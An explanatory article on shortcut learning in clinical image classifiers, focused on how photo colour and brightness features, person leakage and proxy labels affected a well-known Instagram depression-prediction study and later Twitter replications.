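# Shortcut learning in clinical prediction: when image colour and brightness stand in for the diagnosis

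## What is a shortcut, and how are brightness and colour measured?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model reaches correct answers by a rule that has little to do with the task its developers set. In medicine the task is usually to predict a diagnosis, often from images such as X-rays, photographs of moles, slides of stained tissue or, in one much-discussed study of depression, people's Instagram photos. Some differences in brightness and colour between such images have medical causes, but many come from the camera, the scanner, the lighting or a filter. If the images of ill people happen to be darker than those of healthy people, a model can score well by measuring darkness, until it is given images in which the coincidence no longer holds.

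### Training and testing an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that computes a score from the pixels of an image, such as a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the person is to have pneumonia. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which contain thousands to many millions of adjustable numbers. Developers train the network on images already labelled as showing pneumonia or not. An algorithm compares the network's scores with the labels and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Nobody specifies which parts of the image matter, so the network can learn to use any pattern that lowers the error.

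A large enough network can memorise its training images, so a good score on them proves little. Developers therefore hold some data back. Kooi (2022), in *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, describes the usual cycle, in which developers split the data into training, validation and test sets. They fit the model on the training set, check it on the validation set, change something and repeat until the result is good enough. They use the test set only after that, to report the final performance. The split is normally random, so the test images come from the same hospitals, cameras and years as the training images. An external test uses data from a different place, platform or time.

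Turning a score into a yes or no requires a cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A model that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0, the same as a coin toss.

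The AUC, or area under the curve, does not require choosing a cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible cut-off. More simply, the AUC is the chance that a random person with the condition gets a higher score than a random person without it (Bujang, 2026, *Guidelines for setting cut-off scores in AUC (AUC-GUIDE)*). Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Both the AUC and J can fall below chance level, although textbook accounts often treat it as the floor. A model that ranks people the wrong way round has an AUC below 0.5 and can have a negative J, and shortcuts can cause this.

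Precision is the share of flagged people who really have the condition. Medical papers tend to call it positive predictive value, and computer scientists tend to call sensitivity "recall"; *Metrics reloaded* (2022) lists both pairs as synonyms. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, precision depends directly on how common the condition is among the people tested. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) gives the formula:

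precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.8 has a precision of 0.8 in a study where half the participants are ill. In a population where 5% are ill, its precision drops to about 0.17, so roughly five out of six people it flags are healthy. Studies that recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people can therefore make a model look much more useful than it is, even if the model uses no shortcuts.

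### Shortcuts and overfitting

The standard definition of a shortcut, from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), is a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails when conditions change. In the paper's smallest example, a network had to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new drawings with the same layout, but its performance fell to random guessing when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned to use the position of the shapes to tell them apart.

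At least three rules would have passed the original test: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The share of white pixels in a black-and-white drawing is its average brightness, so even this toy problem allowed a brightness shortcut. No amount of testing on drawings with the same layout and sizes could have distinguished the three rules.

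A shortcut differs from overfitting, the better-known fault. An overfitted model has learned accidental features of its training images, so it fails on new ones, even from the same source. A shortcut relies on a real regularity in the source, so a model that uses one can still perform well on new images from that source.

| Kind of rule | Training images | New images, same source | New images, changed conditions |
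|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails |
| Intended | works | works | works |

A held-out test set, the usual defence against overfitting, gives no protection against shortcuts. More data from the same source should also reduce overfitting, but Geirhos and colleagues stress that shortcuts do not go away just because a dataset grows.

They also concede that people can disagree about which rule is the intended one. Everyone agrees that stars and moons should be told apart by shape. The intended rule may be less obvious for a diagnosis, because colour can be a symptom, as with the yellow skin of jaundice. Evidence that a model uses colour therefore doesn't by itself show that it has learned a shortcut.

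### Confounders and distribution shift

Many shortcuts are predictive because of a confounder, a third factor that affects both the image and the chance of the diagnosis. Kooi gives the example of two hospitals that scan lungs, one using only Siemens machines and the other only Philips. Smoking is more common near the Siemens hospital, and so are smoking-related lung nodules. The hospital therefore affects both how a scan looks and what it is likely to contain, so scanner and nodule type are correlated although neither causes the other.

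A model can exploit such a link. In another of Kooi's examples, images from two manufacturers' machines differ visibly in average brightness, and in the training data all of one manufacturer's images show disease while all of the other's are healthy. If the manufacturer is much easier to detect than the disease, the model may learn to recognise the machine and get a perfect training score. Its accuracy would be 50% on data where each manufacturer supplies half of the diseased images and half of the healthy ones.

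Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is later used on. It can worsen a model's performance even when the model uses no shortcut. Kooi imagines a model that detects every case on one manufacturer's images and half the cases on another's. Its overall sensitivity is 95% with a 90:10 mix of the two and 55% with the mix reversed.

With a shortcut, the fall can be larger. If 90% of the ill patients at a hospital but only 10% of the healthy ones go through the brighter of two scanners, the rule "bright means ill" has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9, and a J of 0.8. At a second hospital, which assigns patients to scanners at random, both measures are 0.5 and J is 0. At a third, where 10% of the ill patients and 90% of the healthy ones go through the brighter scanner, both are 0.1 and J is −0.8. The rule and the disease are the same at all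 three hospitals. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, illustrate distribution shift with this kind of reversal, where a correlation is positive in training and negative in testing. They also point out that the literature uses "shortcut", "spurious correlation", "confounder" and "Clever Hans behaviour" (after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its questioner's posture) for much the same phenomenon. It helps to distinguish the confounder, which is a factor in the world such as the scanner, from the shortcut, which is the rule the model learns from it.

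### Objects, sources and whole-image properties

Some medical shortcuts rely on objects in the image. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, list rulers and ink marks next to suspicious moles, measuring marks on ultrasound images, and chest drains used to treat a collapsed lung. Other cues show where an image was taken. Hospitals use different scanners and protocols, which give their images a recognisable style. That style can correlate with the diagnosis, because a cancer centre has more cancer patients than a community hospital. The remaining cues are properties of the whole image, such as how bright it is, how vivid its colours are, or how far they lean towards yellow.

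These categories overlap. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia model that could identify the hospital from objects in the X-ray, such as a metal token. Brightness can also reveal which scanner produced an image. The distinction still matters because it affects what researchers can do about a cue. Lin and colleagues tested a model that outlines the fetal head in ultrasound images. When they erased the text and measuring marks from the images, the model's average overlap with a doctor's outline fell from 77 to 71 on a scale of 100, which showed that it had relied on the text and marks. Researchers can't erase the brightness of a photograph in the same way, because every pixel carries some of it, including the pixels that contain any real sign of disease.

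### Value, saturation and hue

A digital colour photo stores each pixel as three numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255. Studies of photo colour often convert these into hue, saturation and value, or HSV. Smith (1978), in *Color Gamut Transform Pairs*, set out this system for painting programs, so that people could choose a colour much as a painter mixes one: take a pure hue, lighten it with white, darken it with black. Write max and min for the largest and smallest of a pixel's three numbers. Then:

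- Value = max / 255
- Saturation = (max − min) / max, or 0 for pure black
- Hue is an angle on a colour circle with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. If red is the largest number, hue = 60° × (green − blue) / (max − min). If green is the largest, it is 120° + 60° × (blue − red) / (max − min), and if blue is, 240° + 60° × (red − green) / (max − min). A negative result gets 360° added.

The pixel (200, 150, 100), for example, is a light orange-brown. Its value is 200/255, or 0.78. Its saturation is (200 − 100)/200, or 0.5. Its hue is 60° × 50/100, or 30°, which is orange.

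The usual formula for turning a photo black and white is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, according to *Color conversions*, a page in the manual of the widely used image-processing library OpenCV. For this pixel, the result is about 159, which replaces all three numbers. The table adds a few other edits that photo filters typically make.

| Edit | Red, green, blue | Value | Saturation | Hue |
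|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200, 150, 100 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 30° |
| Black and white | 159, 159, 159 | 0.62 | 0 | undefined |
| Half as bright | 100, 75, 50 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 30° |
| Faded (40 added to each) | 240, 190, 140 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 30° |
| Warmer (30 added to red) | 230, 150, 100 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 23° |

The scene is the same in every row, but a black-and-white filter alone changes all three numbers.

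Value is the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue numbers, so the drop from 0.78 to 0.62 does not mean that the photo looks darker. Smith warned against confusing value with brightness. Pure red, yellow and white all have the same value, though red has a third of the brightness of white if brightness is the average of the three primaries. The black-and-white conversion takes a weighted average of the three numbers, which cannot exceed the largest of them. It therefore lowers the value of every coloured pixel, apart from rounding, and leaves greys unchanged. Pure red, for example, goes from 1 to 0.30. A study that measures "brightness" as mean value will record black-and-white photos as darker than their colour originals, regardless of how bright they look.

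Saturation can be misleadingly high in dark pixels. A pixel of (3, 0, 0) looks black, yet its saturation is (3 − 0)/3 = 1, the maximum. In *A 3D-polar Coordinate Colour Representation Suitable for Image Analysis*, Hanbury and Serra show a test image in which some black pixels are more saturated than the colourful areas they surround. They recommend using max − min without the division, but the version with the division is still common, so a dim, grainy night photo can score as vivid.

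### Why hue needs its own average

Hue is the hardest to average because it is measured as an angle around a circle. Two reds at 350° and 10° lie 20° apart, on either side of pure red, but their ordinary average is 180°, which is cyan, the opposite colour.

A circular mean treats each hue as an arrow of length one that points in the direction of its angle. If the arrows are laid end to end, the mean hue is the direction from the start of the first arrow to the tip of the last. The tangent of the mean angle is the sum of the sines of all the angles divided by the sum of their cosines, and the signs of the two sums show which quarter of the circle the angle falls in. For 350° and 10°, the sines cancel and the cosines add up to 1.97, so the mean is 0°, pure red. The distance from start to finish divided by the number of arrows measures how well the hues agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Here it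 is 0.985. For a red and a cyan pixel it is 0, and the mean hue is undefined.

The circular mean does not solve the problem of grey pixels, whose hue is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Smith suggested reusing the hue of the last colour converted, which is sensible in a painting program. OpenCV instead records 0, the code for red, so a black-and-white photo gets a mean hue of exactly 0° with perfect agreement, as though every pixel were red. Hanbury and Serra weight each arrow by the pixel's saturation, so grey pixels have arrows of length zero and do not affect the mean.

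Once every pixel has its three numbers, they are usually averaged over the image. The result is a low-level image statistic, which stays the same even if the pixels are shuffled at random until nobody could recognise a face or a beach. Hänsel, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Utilizing Instagram Data to Identify Usage Patterns Associated With Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders*, processed 11,947 Instagram posts. They averaged saturation and value over the pixels of each photo, used a circular mean for hue, and then averaged over each person's photos. Their hues run from 0 to 179 because OpenCV halves the angle to fit it into a single byte, so an orange of 30° appears as 15. Their saturation and value run from 0 to 255. Anyone comparing colour figures across studies has to check the scales first.

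## How did a model come to predict depression from the colour of Instagram photos?

The best-known use of such averages in mental health is a model that Andrew Reece, a graduate student at Harvard, and Christopher Danforth of the University of Vermont described in a preprint in August 2016. It used the hue, saturation and value of a user's Instagram photos, along with a handful of other numbers, to predict whether the user was depressed. They wrote in the journal version, *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression* (2017), that their models outperformed the average unaided general practitioner.

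Medical Xpress (2017) reported that the program had assessed depression accurately 70% of the time, but that figure is the model's sensitivity. Only about 60% of its classifications were correct, and answering "depressed" every time would have been correct 54% of the time on the same data. Reece told the same outlet that the work was preliminary and needed replication.

### Who took part

Reece and Danforth recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and collected the data between February and April 2016. They ran separate surveys for depressed and healthy participants. People who took the depression survey gave the date of their first clinical diagnosis, or an approximate date if they could not remember, and filled in the CES-D, a standard questionnaire about depressive symptoms. The survey for healthy participants asked for age and gender,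 and whether the person had ever been pregnant or had a diagnosis of depression, post-traumatic stress disorder or cancer. It covered such different conditions because it also served three other studies.

In the depression survey, 84 people finished and shared their accounts. The researchers dropped the 13 who scored below 22 on the CES-D, which left 71. With 95 healthy participants, the study had 166 people and 43,950 photos. The article first stated the exclusion rule backwards, saying that the researchers had dropped everyone who scored 22 or more; the *Erratum to: Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression* (2017) corrected this.

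The depressed participants had both a past diagnosis and current symptoms, while the healthy ones reported no diagnosis. The study therefore left out people who had recovered from depression or who had a diagnosis but mild symptoms, although a screening tool would be used on many such people. Some of the healthy group may also have had undiagnosed depression.

Gender is a possible confounder. According to the supplement to the preprint, Reece and Danforth (2016), *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression*, 65% of the healthy group were women, but the depression survey did not ask about gender, so nobody can now compare the groups. If men and women edit their photos differently and the proportion of women differed between the groups, the model could have been detecting gender. The average ages were close, at 28.8 years for the depressed group and 30.7 for the healthy group.

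Another problem is that 221 of the 509 people who began the survey declined to share their Instagram data, so the results describe only people who were willing to share it. The authors took the refusals as a sign of public distrust of social media research, which seems fair. They give no separate refusal rates for the two surveys, so it is unclear whether refusals affected the makeup of the two groups differently.

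### From photos to user-days

For each photo, the researchers computed the average hue, saturation and value of its pixels, because earlier studies had linked depression with a preference for darker, greyer colours. They also recorded whether the user had applied an Instagram filter, how many likes and comments the photo had received, how many faces it contained, and how many photos the user posted per day. The face counts were rough. In 400 photos that the researchers checked by hand, the software was right about 60% of the time when it reported a face.

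The researchers then combined everything a person had posted on one day into a single observation, a "user-day". This gave 24,713 user-days, of which 13,230 came from depressed participants. Participants supplied about 149 user-days each on average. A few posted far more than the rest, which raised the mean number of photos per person to 265, compared with a median of 122.5.

Reece and Danforth built their All-data model from all of these data. For their Pre-diagnosis model, they kept all the healthy participants' posts but only the posts depressed participants made before their first diagnosis. That left 18,513 user-days, 7,030 of them from the depressed group.

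They analysed each dataset in two ways. Logistic regression gives every feature a weight and adds up the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × hue + b₂ × saturation + b₃ × value + …

Here p is the probability that a user-day belongs to a depressed participant. The sign of each weight shows whether p rises or falls as that feature increases and the others stay the same. The accuracy figures come from a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts user-days with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the mean value is below 0.4, and the forest combines the trees' answers.

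### Bluer, greyer and darker

In the regression on all posts, higher hue, lower saturation and lower value were each associated with depression. The paper describes such photos as bluer, greyer and darker. Depressed participants also posted more often, and their posts received more comments but fewer likes. They were more likely to post photos with faces, but with fewer faces per photo after controlling for the other features.

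The colour differences were tiny. Mean brightness was 0.535 in the depressed group and 0.547 in the healthy group, a gap of about three steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Mean saturation was 0.338 in the depressed group and 0.347 in the healthy group. The standard deviations across user-days within each group were around 0.14 and 0.16, more than ten times the gaps between the groups. If the distributions are roughly bell-shaped, ranking user-days by darkness or greyness alone would give an AUC of about 0.52.

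The word "bluer" is potentially misleading, because the mean hues were 0.345 against 0.338, or 124° against 122° on the colour circle, and both are green. Reece and Danforth describe plain pixel averages and do not mention a circular mean, so the green may simply result from averaging photos of different colours. Treating higher hue values as bluer also makes a pinkish red at 350° bluer than blue itself. The two-degree difference may reflect bluer photos, but the averages alone cannot show this.

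Filters may explain part of the colour result. The supplement's averages imply that depressed participants filtered about 44% of their photos, against 52% for the healthy group. When depressed participants did use a filter, the one they favoured most relative to the healthy group was Inkwell, which turns a photo black and white, although this does not mean that most of them chose it. Relative to depressed participants, the healthy group most favoured Valencia, which lightens the tint.

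Black-and-white filters such as Inkwell lower both saturation and value (brightness). Just two or three extra Inkwell photos per hundred would produce the whole saturation gap between the groups. The regression included whether a photo had a filter but not which one, so it could not distinguish a preference for grey scenes from a preference for one filter.

The researchers also asked other crowdworkers to rate 13,184 of the photos from 0 to 5 for how happy, sad, likable and interesting they seemed. At least three people rated each photo, without knowing that it came from Instagram or anything about who had posted it. They rated the depressed group's photos as slightly sadder (0.84 against 0.76) and less happy (2.30 against 2.51). The sadness ratings had almost no correlation with how blue, grey or dark a photo was (−0.02 with hue, −0.07 with saturation and −0.04 with value).

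Noise in the ratings accounts for some of this, since two people's sadness scores for the same photo correlated at only about 0.19. Correcting for this disagreement would still leave the largest of the three correlations at around −0.11. The paper concludes that the computed features and the human raters were using different information. That is plausible, and colour may well reveal something about mood that people miss, but the same result would appear if colour tracked something unrelated to mood, such as a habitual filter or the phone a person owned.

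### Did the model beat general practitioners?

The benchmark came from a meta-analysis by Mitchell, Vaze and Rao, which pooled 118 studies and 50,371 patient outcomes. The doctors in those studies judged, without questionnaires or other aids, whether patients were depressed. Reece and Danforth reported the figures in the first five rows below, and the last three rows are derived from those figures and the make-up of each dataset.

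| Measure | General practitioners | All-data model | Pre-diagnosis model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.510 | 0.697 | 0.318 |
| Specificity | 0.813 | 0.478 | 0.833 |
| Precision | 0.42 | 0.604 | 0.541 |
| Negative predictive value (share of unflagged cases that are healthy) | 0.858 | 0.579 | 0.665 |
| F1 (a combined score for precision and sensitivity) | 0.461 | 0.647 | 0.401 |
| Share of cases that are depressed | 21.9% | 53.5% | 38.0% |
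| Youden's J | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Precision if 21.9% are depressed | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The All-data model had higher sensitivity, precision and F1 than the practitioners, so the authors could write that it improved on them on most metrics. Its advantage in precision and F1 depends on the share of depressed cases in the data. Flagging every user-day as depressed would have given a precision of 0.54 and an F1 of 0.70, which is higher than the model's F1.

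Suppose instead that the model and the doctors assess the same 1,000 people, of whom 219 are depressed. With the sensitivity and specificity in the table, the model flags 153 depressed people and 408 healthy ones, so about 27% of those it flags are depressed. The doctors flag 112 depressed people and 146 healthy ones, which makes their figure 43%. The meta-analysis gives 42%, and pooled figures often differ slightly in this way. The Pre-diagnosis model's apparent advantage in precision, 54% against 42%, also reverses when it and the doctors assess the same people. These calculations assume that the models would keep their sensitivity and specificity in a new population, which is optimistic.

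The doctors do clearly better than both models on Youden's J, which does not depend on prevalence. J weighs missed cases and false alarms equally, though, and a screening programme might accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer people. Even then, the All-data model would have no advantage over the doctors. If they also flagged a random 41% of the patients they would otherwise have passed as healthy, their false alarms would rise to the model's level, and they would find 71% of the depressed patients, against the model's 70%. The Pre-diagnosis model raises about as many false alarms as the doctors do but finds only 32% of cases, compared with their 51%.

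One sentence in the article gives 42% as the doctors' success rate at diagnosing depressed patients, which may have made them look worse than they were. The figure reads like a sensitivity, but in the table it is their precision. Even if their sensitivity were 0.42, their J would be 0.23, still higher than either model's.

The two sets of figures measure different things, because the doctors judged patients, whereas the model classified days of posting by other people. Reece and Danforth acknowledged some of this. They called the comparison an informal benchmark and conceded in a footnote that comparing such figures is not a statistically robust way to compare models. Reece was blunter in an interview for NPR, carried in Central Florida Public Media's *Instagramming In Black And White?* (2016): "You can't even really compare the two in a formal sense." He and Danforth also published a similar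 study of tweets with four colleagues, Reece, Reagan and colleagues (2017), *Forecasting the onset and course of mental illness with Twitter data*. They noted in its abstract that the doctors' figures came from a separate population, a qualification missing from the abstract of the Instagram article.

### One measurement per person, many days

Guntuku, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues ran a larger study, *What Twitter Profile and Posted Images Reveal about Depression and Anxiety* (2019). They objected that Reece and Danforth had analysed each user's photos by day but had measured depression only once per person, with a questionnaire.

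The researchers analysed posts by day because depression comes and goes, and they thought it would be misleading to treat someone's entire posting history as one depressed unit. But dividing the history into days does not show which days were the depressed ones. Every user-day took its owner's label, including days that might lie years from any episode. A model trained on such labels learns to distinguish the kind of person in the depressed group from the kind outside it, and it could use any lasting difference between them.

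The objection also affects how certain the results are. The regression treated the 24,713 user-days as independent, but a person who likes dim photos on Monday probably likes them on Tuesday too. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of observations per person and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between people. With 149 user-days per person and an illustrative ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 15.8, so the dataset would carry about as much information as 1,560 independent observations.

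If the user-days were independent, the gap of 0.012 in value between the groups would be more than six times its standard error, which would be very strong evidence of a difference. With the correction, it is about 1.7 times, below the usual threshold of two. The true ρ could be lower or higher than 0.1, and the uneven posting weakens the evidence further.

The filter result has the same weakness. Its p-value, about 10⁻¹⁶³, comes from a test that treats each photo's filter as independent evidence, so one person with several hundred Inkwell photos could change that value substantially.

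### Did the model already know the people in the test?

Repeated observations of the same person create another risk when they are split between the training and test data. The model can then learn to identify the person and reproduce that person's label, which is called person leakage. Someone whose photos always get around 40 likes, rarely show faces and look faded is fairly easy to identify from those features. If their photos from Tuesday are in the training data and their photos from Wednesday are in the test data, the model can classify Wednesday correctly without having learned anything about depression.

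According to the supplement, the researchers trained their classifiers on a random 70% of "total observations", which were user-days, and tested them on the remaining 30%. Read literally, this puts nearly everybody in both sets, because the chance that all of a person's days land in the same set is below one in a thousand for anyone with 20 or more. But neither the article, which names a public code repository, nor the supplement explicitly says whether the researchers kept each user's days together, so person leakage is likely but not established. The later Twitter study, which adopted its methods from this one, describes the same random split of observations.

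The small spread of the reported scores is a further hint that the data were split by user-day rather than by person. Over five randomised runs, the All-data model's sensitivity had a standard deviation of 0.008 and its specificity had one of 0.012. If each run tested the model on a fresh 30% of user-days, sampling alone would produce standard deviations of about 0.007 and 0.009. If each run instead used a fresh 30% of the people, roughly 50 of them, a few heavy posters could have shifted the scores by several percentage points. But five runs on one fixed split could also produce a small spread, so the spread alone doesn't prove that the data were split by user-day.

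How much could leakage matter? In 2026, Sha, Qualter and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Detection*, measured its effect in a neighbouring field, the detection of depression from voice recordings. They took recordings of people reading the same short passage about rainbows, so that the choice of words could not give anyone away, and cut each in half. Their classifier labelled a recording by majority vote among the five most similar recordings it had seen. In one condition it learned from the first halves of some people's recordings and classified the second halves of other people's. In the other condition, the same people could appear on both sides. The averages over 50 runs were:

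| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people in training and test | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Same people in both | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.28 |

Leakage more than doubled J but barely changed accuracy, so anyone looking only at accuracy would have missed it. The experiment was also a fairly mild case of leakage, because many published studies cut recordings into much shorter pieces, and neighbouring short pieces of one person's speech resemble each other more than two long halves do.

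The team also audited 25 published studies of depression and speech, and found that 12 had leaked data or were at high risk of it. When the team tested three standard classifiers on people from five specialist clinics, keeping the speakers used for training separate from those used for testing, J for depression was between 0.01 and 0.08. One of the classifiers, a random forest, reached 78% accuracy mostly by classifying people as healthy, and its sensitivity was 14%.

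Other reviews found similar problems. *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning* estimated depression severity from a widely used set of interviews and found that a model without leakage did worse than always guessing the average score. Northeastern University's *Key biases in AI models used for detecting depression on social media* describes a review of 47 studies, about 17% of which had not properly divided their data into training, validation and test sets.

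Leakage can't be assumed to have as large an effect with photos as with voices, because a voice is far more distinctive than a day's average colour, although likes and posting habits may make up some of the difference. The All-data model's J of 0.18 is also too low for leakage to have helped it enormously. However, leakage added 0.17 to J in the voice experiment, and an effect of that size would account for almost all of the Instagram model's score.

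### What the posts from before diagnosis can settle

People who receive a diagnosis of depression may come to identify with it and choose gloomier pictures to match, in which case a model would detect how they present themselves and not the illness. Reece and Danforth built the Pre-diagnosis model to address this by leaving out everything people posted after their diagnosis. This largely removes the problem, and the model still did somewhat better than chance. Many studies of this kind do not include this sensible check.

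Some self-presentation may remain, because people often suspect that they are depressed before a doctor confirms it. For the same reason, a post made before the diagnosis may still date from after the illness began, so the result does not show that photos can predict depression in people who are still well. The model also keeps the other problems, with the same participants, unrecorded gender, a single label per person and apparently the same random split. The paper argued that the model's accuracy was probably a lower bound because it had less data to learn from, but this holds only if leakage did not inflate the score.

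Restricting the posts also introduced a difference between the groups. About 90% of the first diagnoses fell between 2013 and 2015, so the depressed group's remaining photos mostly came from those years or earlier, while the healthy group's ran up to early 2016. Phones and popular filters changed over that period, and the paper warns that models like its own degrade as habits change.

The averages in Reece and Danforth's supplement suggest that timing mattered. The supplement reports them for all of the depressed group's user-days and for those before diagnosis, so subtraction gives the averages for the roughly 6,200 user-days after diagnosis.

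| Average per user-day | Healthy | Depressed, before diagnosis | Depressed, after diagnosis (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.338 | 0.360 | 0.328 |
| Saturation | 0.347 | 0.348 | 0.327 |
| Value | 0.547 | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| Likes | 18.9 | 12.7 | 20.1 |

Of the differences between the two groups' photos, only the darkness of the depressed group's photos appeared both before and after diagnosis. Their hue was higher than the healthy group's before diagnosis and lower afterwards. Before diagnosis they were no greyer, and low saturation was linked to depression only after the regression adjusted for the other features. Even for darkness, confidence in the link dropped from 99% to 90% when the regression used only posts from before diagnosis.

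The depressed group's likes also reverse, from fewer than the healthy group's to slightly more. Accounts tend to gain followers as they age, so older posts would have fewer likes whether or not their owner was depressed. Hue may also have drifted over time as cameras and filters changed. Treatment, or the diagnosis itself, could also have changed what people posted. Comparing photos that both groups took in the same months would help distinguish these explanations, but the published averages do not allow it.

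## Has the link between photo colour and mental illness held in other samples?

A fair test of Reece and Danforth's colour result would need new participants, a way to establish who is ill without looking at their posts, the same colour averages, and a comparison between people instead of days. Each study below meets some of these conditions, but none meets them all. Most of the studies that measured colour found less colour in the photos of people with signs of mental illness. The results for brightness and hue are much less consistent, and the size of the link depends heavily on how the researchers decided who was ill.

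### Depression scores from a questionnaire and from tweets

Guntuku and colleagues studied two groups of Twitter users and averaged each user's images into a single set of numbers. In the smaller group, 887 people filled in an anxiety scale and the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire. The image analysis covers the 560 of them who had posted at least 20 images. The larger group, 4,132 users, had taken neither questionnaire, so the researchers estimated their depression from the words in their tweets.

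To do this, they used data from 28,749 Facebook users who had taken a personality test with scales for depression and anxiety. They fitted a formula to predict each person's test score from the words, phrases and topics in their status updates. On Facebook, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The team then applied the formula to the Twitter users' tweets, leaving out any that came with an image so that captions could not tie the scores to the pictures.

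An estimate like this is a proxy label for a clinical diagnosis. A questionnaire score is also a proxy, but a closer one. A model trained on proxy labels learns whatever predicts them, including features that predict their errors. If the formula gives teenagers high depression scores because of the way they write, anything in their photos that reveals their age will help a model predict the score, whether or not they are depressed.

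The researchers computed 44 colour features from the images, including average saturation and value, the number of distinct hues, and the shares of warm and cold colours. They tested the predictions with ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the users into ten groups, training a model on nine, testing it on the tenth, and repeating this until they had tested every group. No user was in both the training and test data for the same round, which rules out person leakage. The table shows how well the predicted scores correlated with the labels.

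| Image features | Depression, from tweets | Depression, from questionnaire | Anxiety, from tweets | Anxiety, from questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.446 | 0.070 | 0.441 | 0.120 |
| Aesthetic ratings by software | 0.434 | 0.065 | 0.380 | 0.038 |
| Objects and scenes | 0.443 | 0.157 | 0.426 | 0.104 |
| All feature sets combined | 0.554 | 0.151 | 0.532 | 0.167 |

Colour predicted the estimates from tweets as well as any other single set of features in the table, but it barely predicted the questionnaire scores. It accounted for 20% of the variation in the estimated depression scores and 0.5% in the questionnaire scores (calculated by squaring the correlations).

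The team also looked at single features in the larger group, adjusting for age and gender. The share of greyscale photos correlated most strongly with estimated depression, at 0.301. The number of distinct hues correlated at −0.229, average saturation at −0.178 and brightness at about −0.1. The researchers left greyscale images out of all the other colour averages, so black-and-white photos cannot explain the saturation result, although they might explain the one in Reece and Danforth's study. In the questionnaire group, however, none of the single-feature associations remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

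### Why the correlation fell

The researchers concluded from the missing associations that studying such behaviour requires larger samples. They are partly right, because a true correlation of 0.1 could easily fail to reach significance in a group of 560 people. But 560 people would have been enough to detect a link between photo colour and questionnaire scores as strong as the one between photo colour and the estimates from tweets. The standard error of a correlation in a group of 560 is about 0.04, so a greyscale correlation of 0.30, as in the larger group, would be about seven standard errors from zero.

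A small group also gives a model less to learn from, so the researchers trained models on the larger group and tested them on the smaller questionnaire group. A model using aesthetic ratings reached a correlation of 0.164 for depression, about the same as the best model trained on the questionnaire group itself (0.167). The larger group provided several times as much training data, but the correlation was still far below 0.4. Colour may contribute to the 0.164, since the ratings cover vivid colour and colour harmony.

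The quality of the proxy is a more likely explanation. Among the Twitter users who had filled in the questionnaire, the estimates from tweets correlated with the depression scores at only 0.12. If colour were related to the questionnaire scores only through whatever the estimates capture, the expected correlation between the two would be the product of their correlations with the estimates, 0.446 × 0.12, or about 0.05. The observed correlation was 0.070. These figures fit a simple account in which photo colour is related to how people write, which is weakly related to whether they are depressed.

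The two depression scores measure somewhat different things. The formula is meant to estimate a lasting trait from a personality test, while the Beck questionnaire measures recent symptoms. But both groups' anxiety labels are based on the same kind of personality scale, and colour's correlation with anxiety still fell from 0.441 to 0.120. The change of questionnaire therefore cannot be the main reason the link weakened.

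Colour also correlated with age and gender. Average saturation correlated with age at 0.317, more strongly than with estimated depression, and older users posted fewer greyscale photos (−0.237). Women's photos were less saturated than men's (−0.167) and more often greyscale (0.157). The researchers adjusted the single-feature correlations for age and gender, but the 0.446 comes from a model without that adjustment, so some of it could reflect the model detecting which users were young or female. This is plausible because, in their analysis of profile pictures, demographic traits estimated by software predicted estimated depression at 0.254, better than any other set of features, and estimated anxiety at 0.403.

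### People who write that they are depressed

Other Twitter studies use a more direct proxy, whether people write about being depressed. In *Multimodal mental health analysis in social media*, Yazdavar, Mahdavinejad and colleagues (2020) used a list of 1,500 phrases that indicate depressive symptoms to find users. Three judges from a university psychology department then assessed the users, and the researchers dropped anyone the judges disagreed about. This left 3,981 users with apparent depression and 4,789 who expressed no symptoms in their Twitter data.

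The pictures that the depressed group shared had an average saturation of 0.198, against 0.289 for the others, and their profile pictures showed a similar gap (0.21 against 0.31). The depressed group's pictures also scored lower on colourfulness, which measures how far an image departs from plain grey. The saturation gaps are far larger than in Reece and Danforth's data, where the means differed by less than 0.01.

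The paper's saturation figures are hard to turn into an effect size because it gives no standard deviations and its significance tests probably covered far fewer than its 8,770 users. If the tests had covered everyone, users' average saturation would need a standard deviation of about 0.38, which is possible only if nearly everybody posted either all-grey or fully saturated pictures.

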